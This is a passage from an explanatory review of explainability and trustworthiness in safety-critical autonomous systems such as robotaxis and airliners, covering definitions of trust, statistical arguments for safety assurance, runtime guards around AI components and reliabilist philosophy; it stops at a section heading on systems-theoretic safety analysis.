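# Explainability and trustworthiness in safety-critical autonomous systems

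## What do explainability and trustworthiness mean, and how do they differ?

An autonomous system is a machine that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include driverless cars, some aircraft functions, drones that inspect mines and robots that work in nuclear plants. Such a system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. Explainability and trustworthiness both matter to anyone deciding whether to use or permit one. A system is explainable if it can give a particular person usable reasons for what it did or will do. It is trustworthy, roughly, if it works properly and gives people good grounds to believe that it does. A system can have either property without the other, although much writing on artificial intelligence (AI) treats explainability as part of trustworthiness or as a way to achieve it.

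A Waymo robotaxi once stopped inside a construction zone, where it disrupted traffic and created hazards. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) treats this as a communication failure, because the car could not tell nearby drivers or traffic controllers why it had stopped. Yet Waymo's cars rarely crash. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, cite the company's figure of over 90% fewer collisions than human drivers. An explanation would have been useful in the construction zone, since a worker who knew that the car had found no lane between the cones could have moved one, but it would not have made the car any better at driving through roadworks.

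### The car and the people around it

Descriptions of driving software usually divide it into four jobs. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a picture of nearby objects and road markings. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. The stop in the construction zone could have started at almost any of these stages. Perception might have mistaken a row of cones for a wall, or planning might have found no legal route past them, and someone watching from the kerb couldn't tell which had happened.

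The parts also differ in how easy they are to explain. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) distinguish symbolic components, which use explicit rules or logic, from sub-symbolic ones such as neural networks, which engineers train on data. Symbolic components are often more transparent and easier to verify, while sub-symbolic ones usually scale better to messy problems. One car may contain both kinds. It also has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its engineers designed it for, such as roads, weather and speeds.

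Several people may want explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour. During testing, a safety driver must take over when something goes wrong, often within seconds. A remote assistant helps the vehicle from an operations centre when it gets stuck. The passenger mostly wants to know whether to worry. An engineer looks for the fault, an assessor judges whether the evidence supports putting the car on the road, and an investigator reconstructs events after a crash. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, lists other interested parties, including insurers, local governments and everyone else on the road.

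### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Explainability is always relative to the person who needs the explanation. "Slowing for roadworks" may satisfy a passenger, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs the camera frame in which the perception system lost the lane. A claim that a car "is explainable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the explanation is for and what question it answers.

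Interpretability is the degree to which a person can directly follow how a model works internally. A planner made of forty written rules is interpretable to someone who can read them. People can't follow a neural network with millions of numerical weights in this way, but engineers can add a separate program that generates explanations of its outputs. This gives the car some explainability without making the network interpretable. Transparency is how much information about the system and its outputs reaches the people who deal with it. A company that hands over every sensor log is transparent, but a passenger with those logs still has no usable explanation of why the car stopped.

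Documents use these terms differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why. In this usage, an account of why the car braked counts as interpretability. None of these properties guarantees that the reasons given are true. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually caused the output, is a separate property.

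### Trust, and how much of it to want

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, ties this attitude to situations in which the person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Operators who are confident in their own skill prefer manual control when their trust in the machine is low.

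In their account, the goal is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can actually do, rather than more trust. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, when the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit these offered. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes the same problem in a driver who keeps hold of the wheel even where the automation would drive more safely.

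Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They want trust to be specific as well as right overall, because a system's capability changes from place to place. A safety driver with well-tuned trust would relax a little on an empty motorway and watch closely at the first orange cone.

This advice matters because people's trust can depend on cues unrelated to a system's capability. Lee and See report that cool colours and a balanced layout can raise people's trust in an interface. In Tate's example, when American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. That might well reassure a nervous traveller, but a regulator could not use it to assess the aircraft's safety.

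### A two-part definition of trustworthiness

Trust is in the person; trustworthiness belongs to the system. The most useful definition for separating it from explainability comes from Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, a group of philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists. Take a system S, a stakeholder H and a context C. S is trustworthy to H in C if and only if both of these hold:

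- S works properly in C.
- If H came to believe that S works properly in C, H would be justified in believing it.

"Works properly" is deliberately vague. Kästner and colleagues point out that meeting every written requirement may not be enough. Their example is a hiring system, which has to be fair even if its specification doesn't mention fairness. Likewise, a car could meet a specification that never mentioned construction zones and still create a hazard in one. The context C plays much the same role as the ODD, since a car may work properly in dry daylight but not in snow.

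The justification condition contains an "if", so H need not believe anything for it to hold. Someone wary of new technology may distrust a navigation system they know to be reliable, but the system is still trustworthy to them. Conversely, a judge who puts great faith in a risk-assessment program that is in fact racist trusts a system that is not trustworthy.

Explanations affect only whether a person is justified in believing that a system works, not how well it works. An explanation on a vehicle's screen does not shorten the stopping distance, but if it is accurate, it can help a person understand the system well enough to have grounds for that belief. Kästner and colleagues are clear that this is a point of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and not an experimental finding.

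There are two complications. First, engineers use explanations to find faults, though it is repairing the faults that makes the car work better. The second, more serious complication is where the system ends. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does what it should, avoids what it should not do, and gets the people who work with it to use it correctly. His example of a failure on the last count is a self-driving car that requires sudden, decisive action from a person after hours of boredom. If the safety driver counts as part of the system, an explanation that prompts a timely takeover makes the whole system work better. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations do help supervisors in this way.

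Because the justification condition includes H, the same machine can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. Kästner and colleagues imagine a new cancer-detection system that may be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail, but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist with no insight into its components. However, the oncologist might have read a good clinical trial of the system, which would be a reason to believe it works even without understanding how. Similarly, few passengers could follow a planner's logic, but they can look up a crash record or rely on a regulator's approval. Explanation is one of several sources of justification, and without the others no opaque system could be trustworthy to anyone.

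Kästner and colleagues rely on an internalist notion of justification, which requires that the grounds for a belief be available to the believer. This creates a problem for the definition if a car works well but gives an invented reason for each manoeuvre, and the passenger cannot tell that the reasons are invented. The passenger's belief that the car works properly would be true and arguably justified, even though it was based on false explanations. Kästner and colleagues speak of accurate explanations, which avoids the problem in practice, but somebody then has to check that the explanations are accurate.

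### Four combinations

An autopilot that follows written rules can be both explainable and trustworthy. It is explainable because a pilot can read the rule behind every turn. It is trustworthy in the flight conditions where engineers have tested it thoroughly, because those tests give the pilot good reason to believe it works.

A robotaxi on ordinary streets inside its ODD could plausibly be trustworthy without being explainable. Passengers cannot follow its learned components and may be told little about any manoeuvre, but collision figures are available. Those figures are not enough to establish that it is trustworthy, because working properly involves more than avoiding collisions. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, notes that some riders have experienced sudden stops and wrong turns as well as crashes, and Yarin and Anand argue that a ride can go badly wrong without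 the car hitting anything.

A shuttle bus whose only rule was to brake fully when its sensor reported an object within ten metres would be explainable but not trustworthy. It could truthfully display this reason each time it braked, and a child could understand it. But at 50 km/h a vehicle needs about 14 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road and no delay, so the shuttle would still be moving when it reached the object. An assessor could see this danger from the explanation, which would therefore justify the belief that the system does not work properly.

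The problem is worse when the reasons are also false. In an experiment in *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave driving scenes to a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, and asked it to justify its answers. In one scene its explanation was wrong, and it then failed on a contrastive follow-up question, which asks why one thing is the case rather than another. A passenger who heard only the first answer would have had a fluent reason and no sign that it was wrong.

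The Waymo car was neither trustworthy nor explainable in the construction zone. It created hazards, so it was not working properly there, and the people around it got no usable reason for the stop. The same car can still be trustworthy on other streets.

### Definitions that make explainability an ingredient

Many official and academic definitions have no clean place for the opaque but trustworthy robotaxi, because they define trustworthiness by a list and put explainability on it. NIST has seven entries:

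- validity and reliability
- safety
- security, together with resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful bias kept in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness. It adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which, read literally, means that a car with a flawless record has weak trustworthiness if it offers no explanations. Elsewhere NIST is less strict, accepting that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting and that an organisation may have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability, but it still calls accurate, opaque systems undesirable. NIST is now revising the framework.

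*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) links the two concepts more closely, putting explainability first among the requirements for trustworthiness. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, make a weaker claim, that the two are closely related and that engineers should design explainability in from the start, as they would safety. Their worked example is a robot in the civil nuclear industry, where both workers and regulators need to trust its decisions.

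*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature and groups the qualities it finds, such as reliability, robustness, security, accountability and ethics. It defines a trustworthiness quality as a property, beyond the system's basic functions, that promotes reliance on the system or enables its adoption in the eyes of its stakeholders. Cool colours also promote reliance, so unless the definition requires reliance to be deserved, it describes trust rather than trustworthiness.

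Not all international standards take the list approach. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) quotes the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC TS 5723, from which NIST borrows its definitions of reliability and safety, as defining trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Meeting expectations is close to working properly, and "verifiable" is close to justification, but the definition does not mention explanation.

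The choice of definition affects how a system is assessed. If trustworthiness is a list of properties that includes explainability, a car that gives no explanations is deficient by definition, however well it performs in tests, and an assessor with a checklist may credit an explanation screen that provides no information about safety. Under the two-part definition, the assessor has to ask what a given explanation lets a given person justifiably believe, and whether test results or operating records would support that belief better. The assessor therefore has to find out whether explanations are needed. The list does have one advantage: engineers can measure its entries one at a time, whereas Kästner and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to measure trustworthiness reliably.

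Máté and colleagues try to keep both. Their review of 128 works found no agreed taxonomy, with schemes ranging from five characteristics to more than forty. They propose two pillars and sort most of NIST's characteristics under them: ability covers validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience, while assessability covers explainability, transparency, interpretability and accountability. Their proposal is nearly the same as the two-part definition but adds measurements, though they concede that metrics for assessability are less standardised than those for ability.

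Some authors use these terms differently. Tate leaves justification out of trustworthiness and instead calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use. He compares AI today with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use "trustworthy" for an approach that tries to assure the AI components themselves instead of guarding them with simpler ones.

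### Why explanations may not raise trust

Some of these distinctions would matter less to industry if explanations reliably made people trust machines. Kästner and colleagues call the assumption that they do the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis, and find it across the literature, often without evidence. The studies they review had mixed results. Some found that explanations increased trust. In one, an explanation made no difference to how just healthcare professionals thought an automated scheduling decision was. Another found that too much information eroded trust, and a third found that explanations either had no effect on trust or reduced it.

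They offer three reasons why this is unsurprising. A person whose trust is already at its maximum cannot trust more. An explanation may reveal a problem in the system. Or the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system, and many explanation methods produce output too technical for lay people. These reasons have different implications for a designer. An explanation that a passenger cannot follow is a bad one, but the explanation of the ten-metre shuttle's rule is good even if a passenger trusts the shuttle less after reading it. A survey that only measures whether trust went up would count both explanations as failures.

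Research on cars has reached similar conclusions. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when in-car voice agents should speak, summarises earlier findings that explaining why a vehicle acts can improve understanding and trust compared with only describing the action. But people's responses also depend on perceived risk, timing, cultural context, the difficulty of the driving and whether the explanation is correct. Telling occupants how uncertain the system is can help them make better-calibrated judgements, which is closer to what Lee and See asked for.

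Kästner and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim for trustworthiness before trust. Designers largely control how a system works and what evidence comes with it, but they have little influence over a user's temperament, past experience or friends' opinions. There is also a moral argument, since mistaken trust in an untrustworthy system can be devastating, while a trustworthy system will usually do less harm even if people doubt it. Trust in a system that does not work also tends not to last. Lee and See's review gives this some support, since it found that a machine's worst behaviour strongly affects trust, and that people remain suspicious of a system that starts out unreliable, even after it improves.

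Disuse weakens this argument, because automation that drives more safely than a car's owner protects nobody while the owner keeps it switched off. Lee and See raise a harder version of the problem, in which the most reliable automation sometimes needs algorithms too complex for operators to understand, and a simpler, less capable machine may give better results in their hands. They call automation that supports well-calibrated reliance "trustable", and keep "trustworthy" for automation that performs efficiently and reliably. They leave open how far interface design and training can reduce this trade-off. Designers still face it in a car with a safety driver, but it matters less in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, where no one on board has to decide from second to second whether to rely on the automation.

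## Can a system be shown to be safe without being explained?

A robotaxi's crash rate can be measured without explaining how the car makes its decisions. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. It found that the cars' rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate.

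The comparison rests on 64 driverless crashes, which is enough to estimate a crash rate, but deaths are much rarer. Human driving in the US leads to about one death per 100 million miles, so a driverless car could cover 50 million miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the average driver. A driving record alone can show that common kinds of failure have become less frequent, but to show the same for the worst failures, engineers must also have had good reason to trust the design before they began counting.

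### How far testing goes

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, did the standard calculation for cars in 2016, and Strigini (2021) repeats it. If a car has a probability p of causing a death in each mile, it has a probability (1 − p)^n of driving n miles without one. To claim with 95% confidence that their car is at least as safe as the average driver, testers need it to drive so many miles without causing a death that a car exactly as dangerous as that driver would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. This takes about 3/p miles, where p is the average driver's probability. In the US in 2013, p was 1.09 in 100 million, so the test would take 275 million miles, or twelve and a half years of non-stop driving for 100 cars at 25 mph.

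Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but that alone doesn't mean the company has passed the test. Those miles have to be free of deaths, and the calculation assumes that the car and its driving conditions stay the same. Waymo's miles come from several cities, and developers normally update their software while the cars are in service.

Matching the average driver may not satisfy the public either. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) quotes Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and Diess thought that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that the cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. By the RAND method, showing a hundredfold improvement would take about 27.5 billion miles without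 a death.

Airliners already have to meet a target of this kind. Under US rules, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type. Together, those aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one failure in a billion flight hours.

If engineers run a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the odds that it will run for another n hours without failing at about 50–50. This result follows if the engineers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, because the chance of surviving a further m hours is then n/(n + m). Engineers would therefore need about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years, to get evidence for a billion hours of safe operation. Even with a thousand copies running side by side,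 the testing would take more than a century.

Even those hours count only if testers draw their test situations at random from the ones the system will meet in service, can reliably tell a failure from a success, and have grounds for thinking that the future will resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions demanding even for a modest target of one failure in a thousand.

### How prior confidence shortens the test

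Regulators do certify airliners, and the safety record bears them out, because engineers know a great deal about the software before anyone tests it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula for what that knowledge is worth. Let a be the engineers' confidence that the software has no fault that could cause the failure in question. If it does have such a fault, let q be its chance of failing in any given hour. Then:

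chance of surviving n hours = a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the first stays constant because software without such a fault never fails in that way.

Suppose an aircraft maker expects its new fleet to fly 100,000 hours in the first year. Its engineers are 95% confident that the flight software has no dangerous faults, and they then test it for 10,000 hours without a failure, which would take about 14 months with one copy or six weeks with ten. They don't know how often a dangerous fault would cause failures if there were one, so they assume the rate that makes their prediction worst. That rate is about one failure in 40,000 hours, because a fault that caused failures much more often would probably have shown up in testing, and one that caused them much less often would probably do no harm in the first year. Even if a fault would cause failures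 at this rate, the software has about a 96% chance of getting through the year without one.

With no prior confidence, the same 10,000 hours would give a chance of 10,000/110,000, or 9%. To reach 96% by testing alone, the engineers would need about 2.7 million hours, or about 300 years of running a single copy. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is the statistical method of assuming the worst case that fits the available knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb for its effect is that, with 95% prior confidence, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely, so the test can be about a tenth as long as the period it has to cover.

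Almost all of the 96% comes from the prior 95%. If the engineers had skipped the test, the formula would still have guaranteed 95%. The test adds a little by ruling out faulty software that fails quickly. The engineers' reasons for being 95% confident therefore matter far more than the number of hours tested.

The maker can repeat the exercise each year, which engineers call bootstrapping. After a safe first year it has a record of 110,000 hours, enough to support a prediction for about a million more, and it can build more aircraft. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far ahead a given record supports a given level of confidence, which they call the confidence horizon. A growing fleet reaches its horizon in less calendar time than a fleet of constant size, so a manufacturer can keep the risk below a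 chosen limit by controlling how quickly it adds vehicles.

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, objects to bootstrapping that starts from test results alone, because it exposes the first road users to a risk that nobody has justified. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping when there is well-founded prior confidence. They concede that early users still face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethically acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable.

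Cars are harder because a is close to zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats fault-free self-driving software as an unrealistic expectation, since the software relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from a weaker belief. Their assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as one. The odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1. In the worst case, this takes ln(19/9) divided by the difference between the human and goal death rates per mile, or about 69 million miles without a death.

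That is a quarter of the RAND figure, but an assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, which is well above it. With 90% prior confidence, supporting a claim of about four deaths per billion miles takes roughly 190 million death-free miles by the same formula, but 3.9 billion if a single death occurs. The increase is so large because, in the worst case, all of the assessor's confidence was in a car that almost never kills, and a death is strong evidence against that belief.

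### Understanding a design and explaining a decision

In aviation, prior confidence comes from work on the design. The guidance document DO-178C lists 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of its four main levels. Many require engineers to trace each requirement through the specification to the code. Rushby and colleagues hypothesise that meeting more objectives makes people more confident that the software has no faults, and that certification works this way in practice. They proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would ever expect to fail. The 95% in the example is therefore a judgement, and the worst-case mathematics does not correct for errors in it.

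Regulators differ on how far to rely on such judgements. Bishop and colleagues report that Western aviation authorities ask for evidence of good practice but not a statistical argument about design faults. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants two separate arguments, one based on the quality of production and the other on independent checks that include statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues find the nuclear approach more realistic, although it usually applies to protection systems that have less extreme targets and that each form one layer among several.

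Both approaches assume that somebody can follow the design. In classical assurance, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, engineers show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that anything else in the code is harmless. Each must hold in every circumstance the system could face. A neural network has no design that engineers can check in this way. Good results on its training examples don't guarantee good results on similar ones. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this work still falls well short of what assurance needs.

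Understanding of this kind is different from an explanation of one decision. "I braked because there was a cone in the lane" explains a single stop, but an assessor needs to know that the car will brake for any obstacle in its lane anywhere in its ODD, including in situations that no one has yet recorded. Ten thousand true explanations might raise confidence a little faster than ten thousand uneventful stops, if engineers could see the same sound mechanism behind all of them, but they would still need an argument that the car will brake whenever it has to in the future.

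Explanations are better at exposing faults. If a faithful explanation shows that the car braked for a shadow, engineers have learned of an important fault from a single event. But a mathematical proof that a planner never chooses a path through an obstacle on its map can justify great confidence even if the planner cannot explain any turn it makes.

### Guarding the AI or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should place as little trust as possible in AI components. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers treat the neural network as untrusted and add a guard, a simpler, separate component that checks the network while it runs and can override it. Car makers have long handled bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way. The safety argument rests mainly on the guard, which engineers can understand and test by established methods.

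The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to assure the AI component itself through careful training, selected data, internal restrictions and testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists an automotive standard of this kind, ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts existing safety standards to AI elements. Several research groups go further and propose writing safety requirements for perception, then collecting enough training data to cover them.

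Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such work as good practice, but they don't think it amounts to assurance. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI" and urge developers to pursue the second. They complain that people who try to make AI trustworthy often describe risks that their methods are far too weak to address. They also accept that the two perspectives are ends of a spectrum, because a guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to perceive its surroundings.

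### Which arrangements can engineers assure?

Checking a self-driving car's planned actions is fairly easy because the physics of braking and steering is well known. It is harder to get a reliable picture of the surroundings to check them against. These are the most important of the eight arrangements that Bloomfield and Rushby compare.

| Arrangement | Assurable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | No | Nothing checks what it sees or does |
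| AI with a conventional backup guard that does its own sensing | Yes | Interventions may be crude or may miss some hazards |
| AI with a guard that uses the AI's own picture | No | The guard inherits every error of perception |
| Different perception systems that feed one shared picture | Weakly | They may fail in the same situations |
| The previous arrangement plus a conventional backup guard | Yes | The backup still has to catch what the rest miss |
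| Several backup guards, each for a small operating domain | Yes | Something has to recognise the domain correctly |

A conventional guard works well when the danger is easy to detect. For example, a neural network may fly a drone as long as the drone stays inside a permitted block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. No one needs to know why the network headed for the boundary. Developers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing the task, such as by giving a driverless shuttle its own fenced track.

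Ordinary streets have no such simple boundary. The nearest equivalent is a collision detector that triggers emergency braking, but forward collisions are only one danger. A US study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. Tests by the American Automobile Association found current emergency braking somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and ineffective against side-on collisions at junctions. Abrupt braking can also be dangerous, and the main driving system has to avoid even safe manoeuvres if they would set off the guard. The table's verdict of "assurable" therefore applies to a guard only for the hazards it covers. For a car, somebody still has to show that covering those hazards is enough.

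Engineers could give the guard the AI's much more detailed picture of the street, but then the guard would also miss any pedestrian the AI failed to detect. The car would still drive into that pedestrian, even if the guard's calculations were provably correct.

Perception is the weak point because a computer has no independent account of the world to check it against. Engineers also cannot specify exactly what every pedestrian looks like to a camera, as they can a stopping distance. Researchers have shown that a small sticker on a traffic sign can make a network misread it. The methods that guarantee resistance to such changes have so far worked only on fairly simple networks, and a network that resisted every such change could still be wrong about what is in front of it. Combining sensors can introduce further errors. In the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, the system detected the pedestrian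 several seconds before the car hit and killed her, but it kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path.

Two different perception systems should do better than one. If each misses a hazard once in 10,000 times and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it once in 100 million times. But if the second system fails in one of every hundred cases where the first does, both will miss it once in a million times, a hundred times as often. Some scenes are hard to interpret, such as the one in San Francisco where another car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, and two systems with different training may both fail on them. Showing that their failures are unrelated would take as much testing as showing that a single system is extremely safe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that diverse perception provides only weak assurance.

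A weakly assured system can still be useful as one layer of several. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that engineers assure to the highest level. The safety argument relies on the shutdown system, and the other two make it less likely to be needed. In a car, a second AI system that moves the car over for an unidentified object can make an emergency stop unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby also favour perception systems that predict the next sensor readings and investigate when the actual readings differ. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes, it may be behind a white lorry that the cameras have not distinguished from the clouds, and the system can slow down until it finds the cause.

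Backups can be less crude when each covers a small operating domain. Radar and hard braking suit slow traffic, while on a motorway a longer-range camera system without machine learning could adjust the speed early. Each backup then has fewer situations to handle, so engineers have less to demonstrate. They must also assure the component that chooses between backups, although this looks much easier than recognising everything on a street.

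Bishop and colleagues point out that no one can estimate how well any guard works apart from the particular vehicle it protects. The guard faces only the dangerous situations that the vehicle's AI creates or fails to avoid, and these may change when the AI is retrained. A guard may therefore meet its specification perfectly and still protect one version of a car better than the next, so the whole vehicle needs its own safety evidence.

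### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Philosophers similarly disagree about when people are justified in relying on a system they don't understand. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. The bioethicist Alex John London made a related argument in 2019, that medicine often relies on treatments proven to work without an explanation of how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

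In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations and named four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in 2021. According to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they argue that transparency alone is not sufficient reason to trust an opaque algorithm. *Beyond transparency* (2025), in which Durán restates the view, defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time and that people have built and maintained using such indicators.

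For many medical uses, testing can supply the evidence that reliabilists require. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 correct results in a row are enough to claim with 95% confidence that a diagnostic tool errs less than once in 1,000 cases, and a large hospital could collect that many. A patient deciding whether to rely on such a tool has little need to know how it works. Zhao and colleagues reach similar conclusions about farm and factory vehicles with modest reliability targets. If the target is one failure in 1,000 miles and the assessor has strong prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough.

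"Most of the time" is much too low a standard for a car. A detector that misses one pedestrian in every 1,000 would easily meet it. Reliabilists can reply that the standard should rise with the stakes, and the 2022 summary suggests that acting on a belief may call for stricter standards than holding it. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that doctors should not blindly follow a reliable system's recommendations. But when the standard approaches one failure in a billion hours, a system's track record can't show that it meets the standard, so the evidence has to come mostly from verification. In conventional software, verification depends on someone understanding the design. On a reliabilist view, passengers may be justified in relying on a reliable car without knowing why it is reliable, but the regulator still has to find out whether it is reliable before letting it on the road.

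Past evidence is also more useful for aspirin than for software, because one tablet is much like the next. A robotaxi company changes its software and moves into new cities, and each change makes the old record weaker evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs another 19 million miles there to support the same claim. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor's strong prior belief applied only to the first city.

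*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) finds a similar limit for a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Even with 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 safe winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Real crash records also vary by city. In IIHS results reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 4% above it in Austin, though IIHS advised caution about the Austin figure.

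The quality of the record matters as well as its length. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that decides whether to let a car's plan go ahead or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log counts failures without distinguishing between these two kinds, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious. Telling them apart is also hard, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking, which requires a model of the car and the traffic around it.

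More recent work on computational reliabilism shifts its focus from the algorithm to the people who use it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, where a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone, as one more sign that the team's outputs are reliable. This approach suits a radiologist who has time to re-examine a scan better than a safety driver who has two seconds to react. In both cases, the team needs its own track record.

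The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that developers should use interpretable models instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards, and she disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A list of three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts equally well. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

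Finding errors like these is one way to justify the prior confidence that shortens testing, so Rudin's case is stronger here than the reliabilists'. But a readable model can still make wrong predictions. Anyone can confirm that the three rules calculate what they should, yet some of the people they mark as likely to reoffend will not. Similarly, engineers could read every line of a rule for recognising pedestrians and still not know how many it would miss, because that also depends on what pedestrians look like.

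Rudin's best examples come from tables of meaningful data, such as ages and criminal records. She accepts that deep learning performs much better in computer vision and that interpretability is harder even to define there. Still, she thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision systems without losing accuracy. Her advice to use interpretable models is easier to follow in the guard than in the perception system. A guard that compares a measured distance with a stopping distance is already an interpretable model, and the safety argument in Bloomfield and Rushby's assured arrangements depends on the guard.

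## What does systems-theoretic safety analysis require?

Engineers can guard only against dangers they know about, and hazard analysis is how they find them. In its older methods, engineers start with parts that might break, such as a valve or a relay, and work out what would happen next. This suits machines that hurt people mainly by breaking, but a driverless car can hurt someone even when every part works as specified.

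Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed an alternative accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and developed it at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control, meaning that the people, software and organisations in charge did not keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. Engineers use two methods based on STAMP: STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before an accident, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to analyse a loss afterwards.

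### Accidents in which every part works

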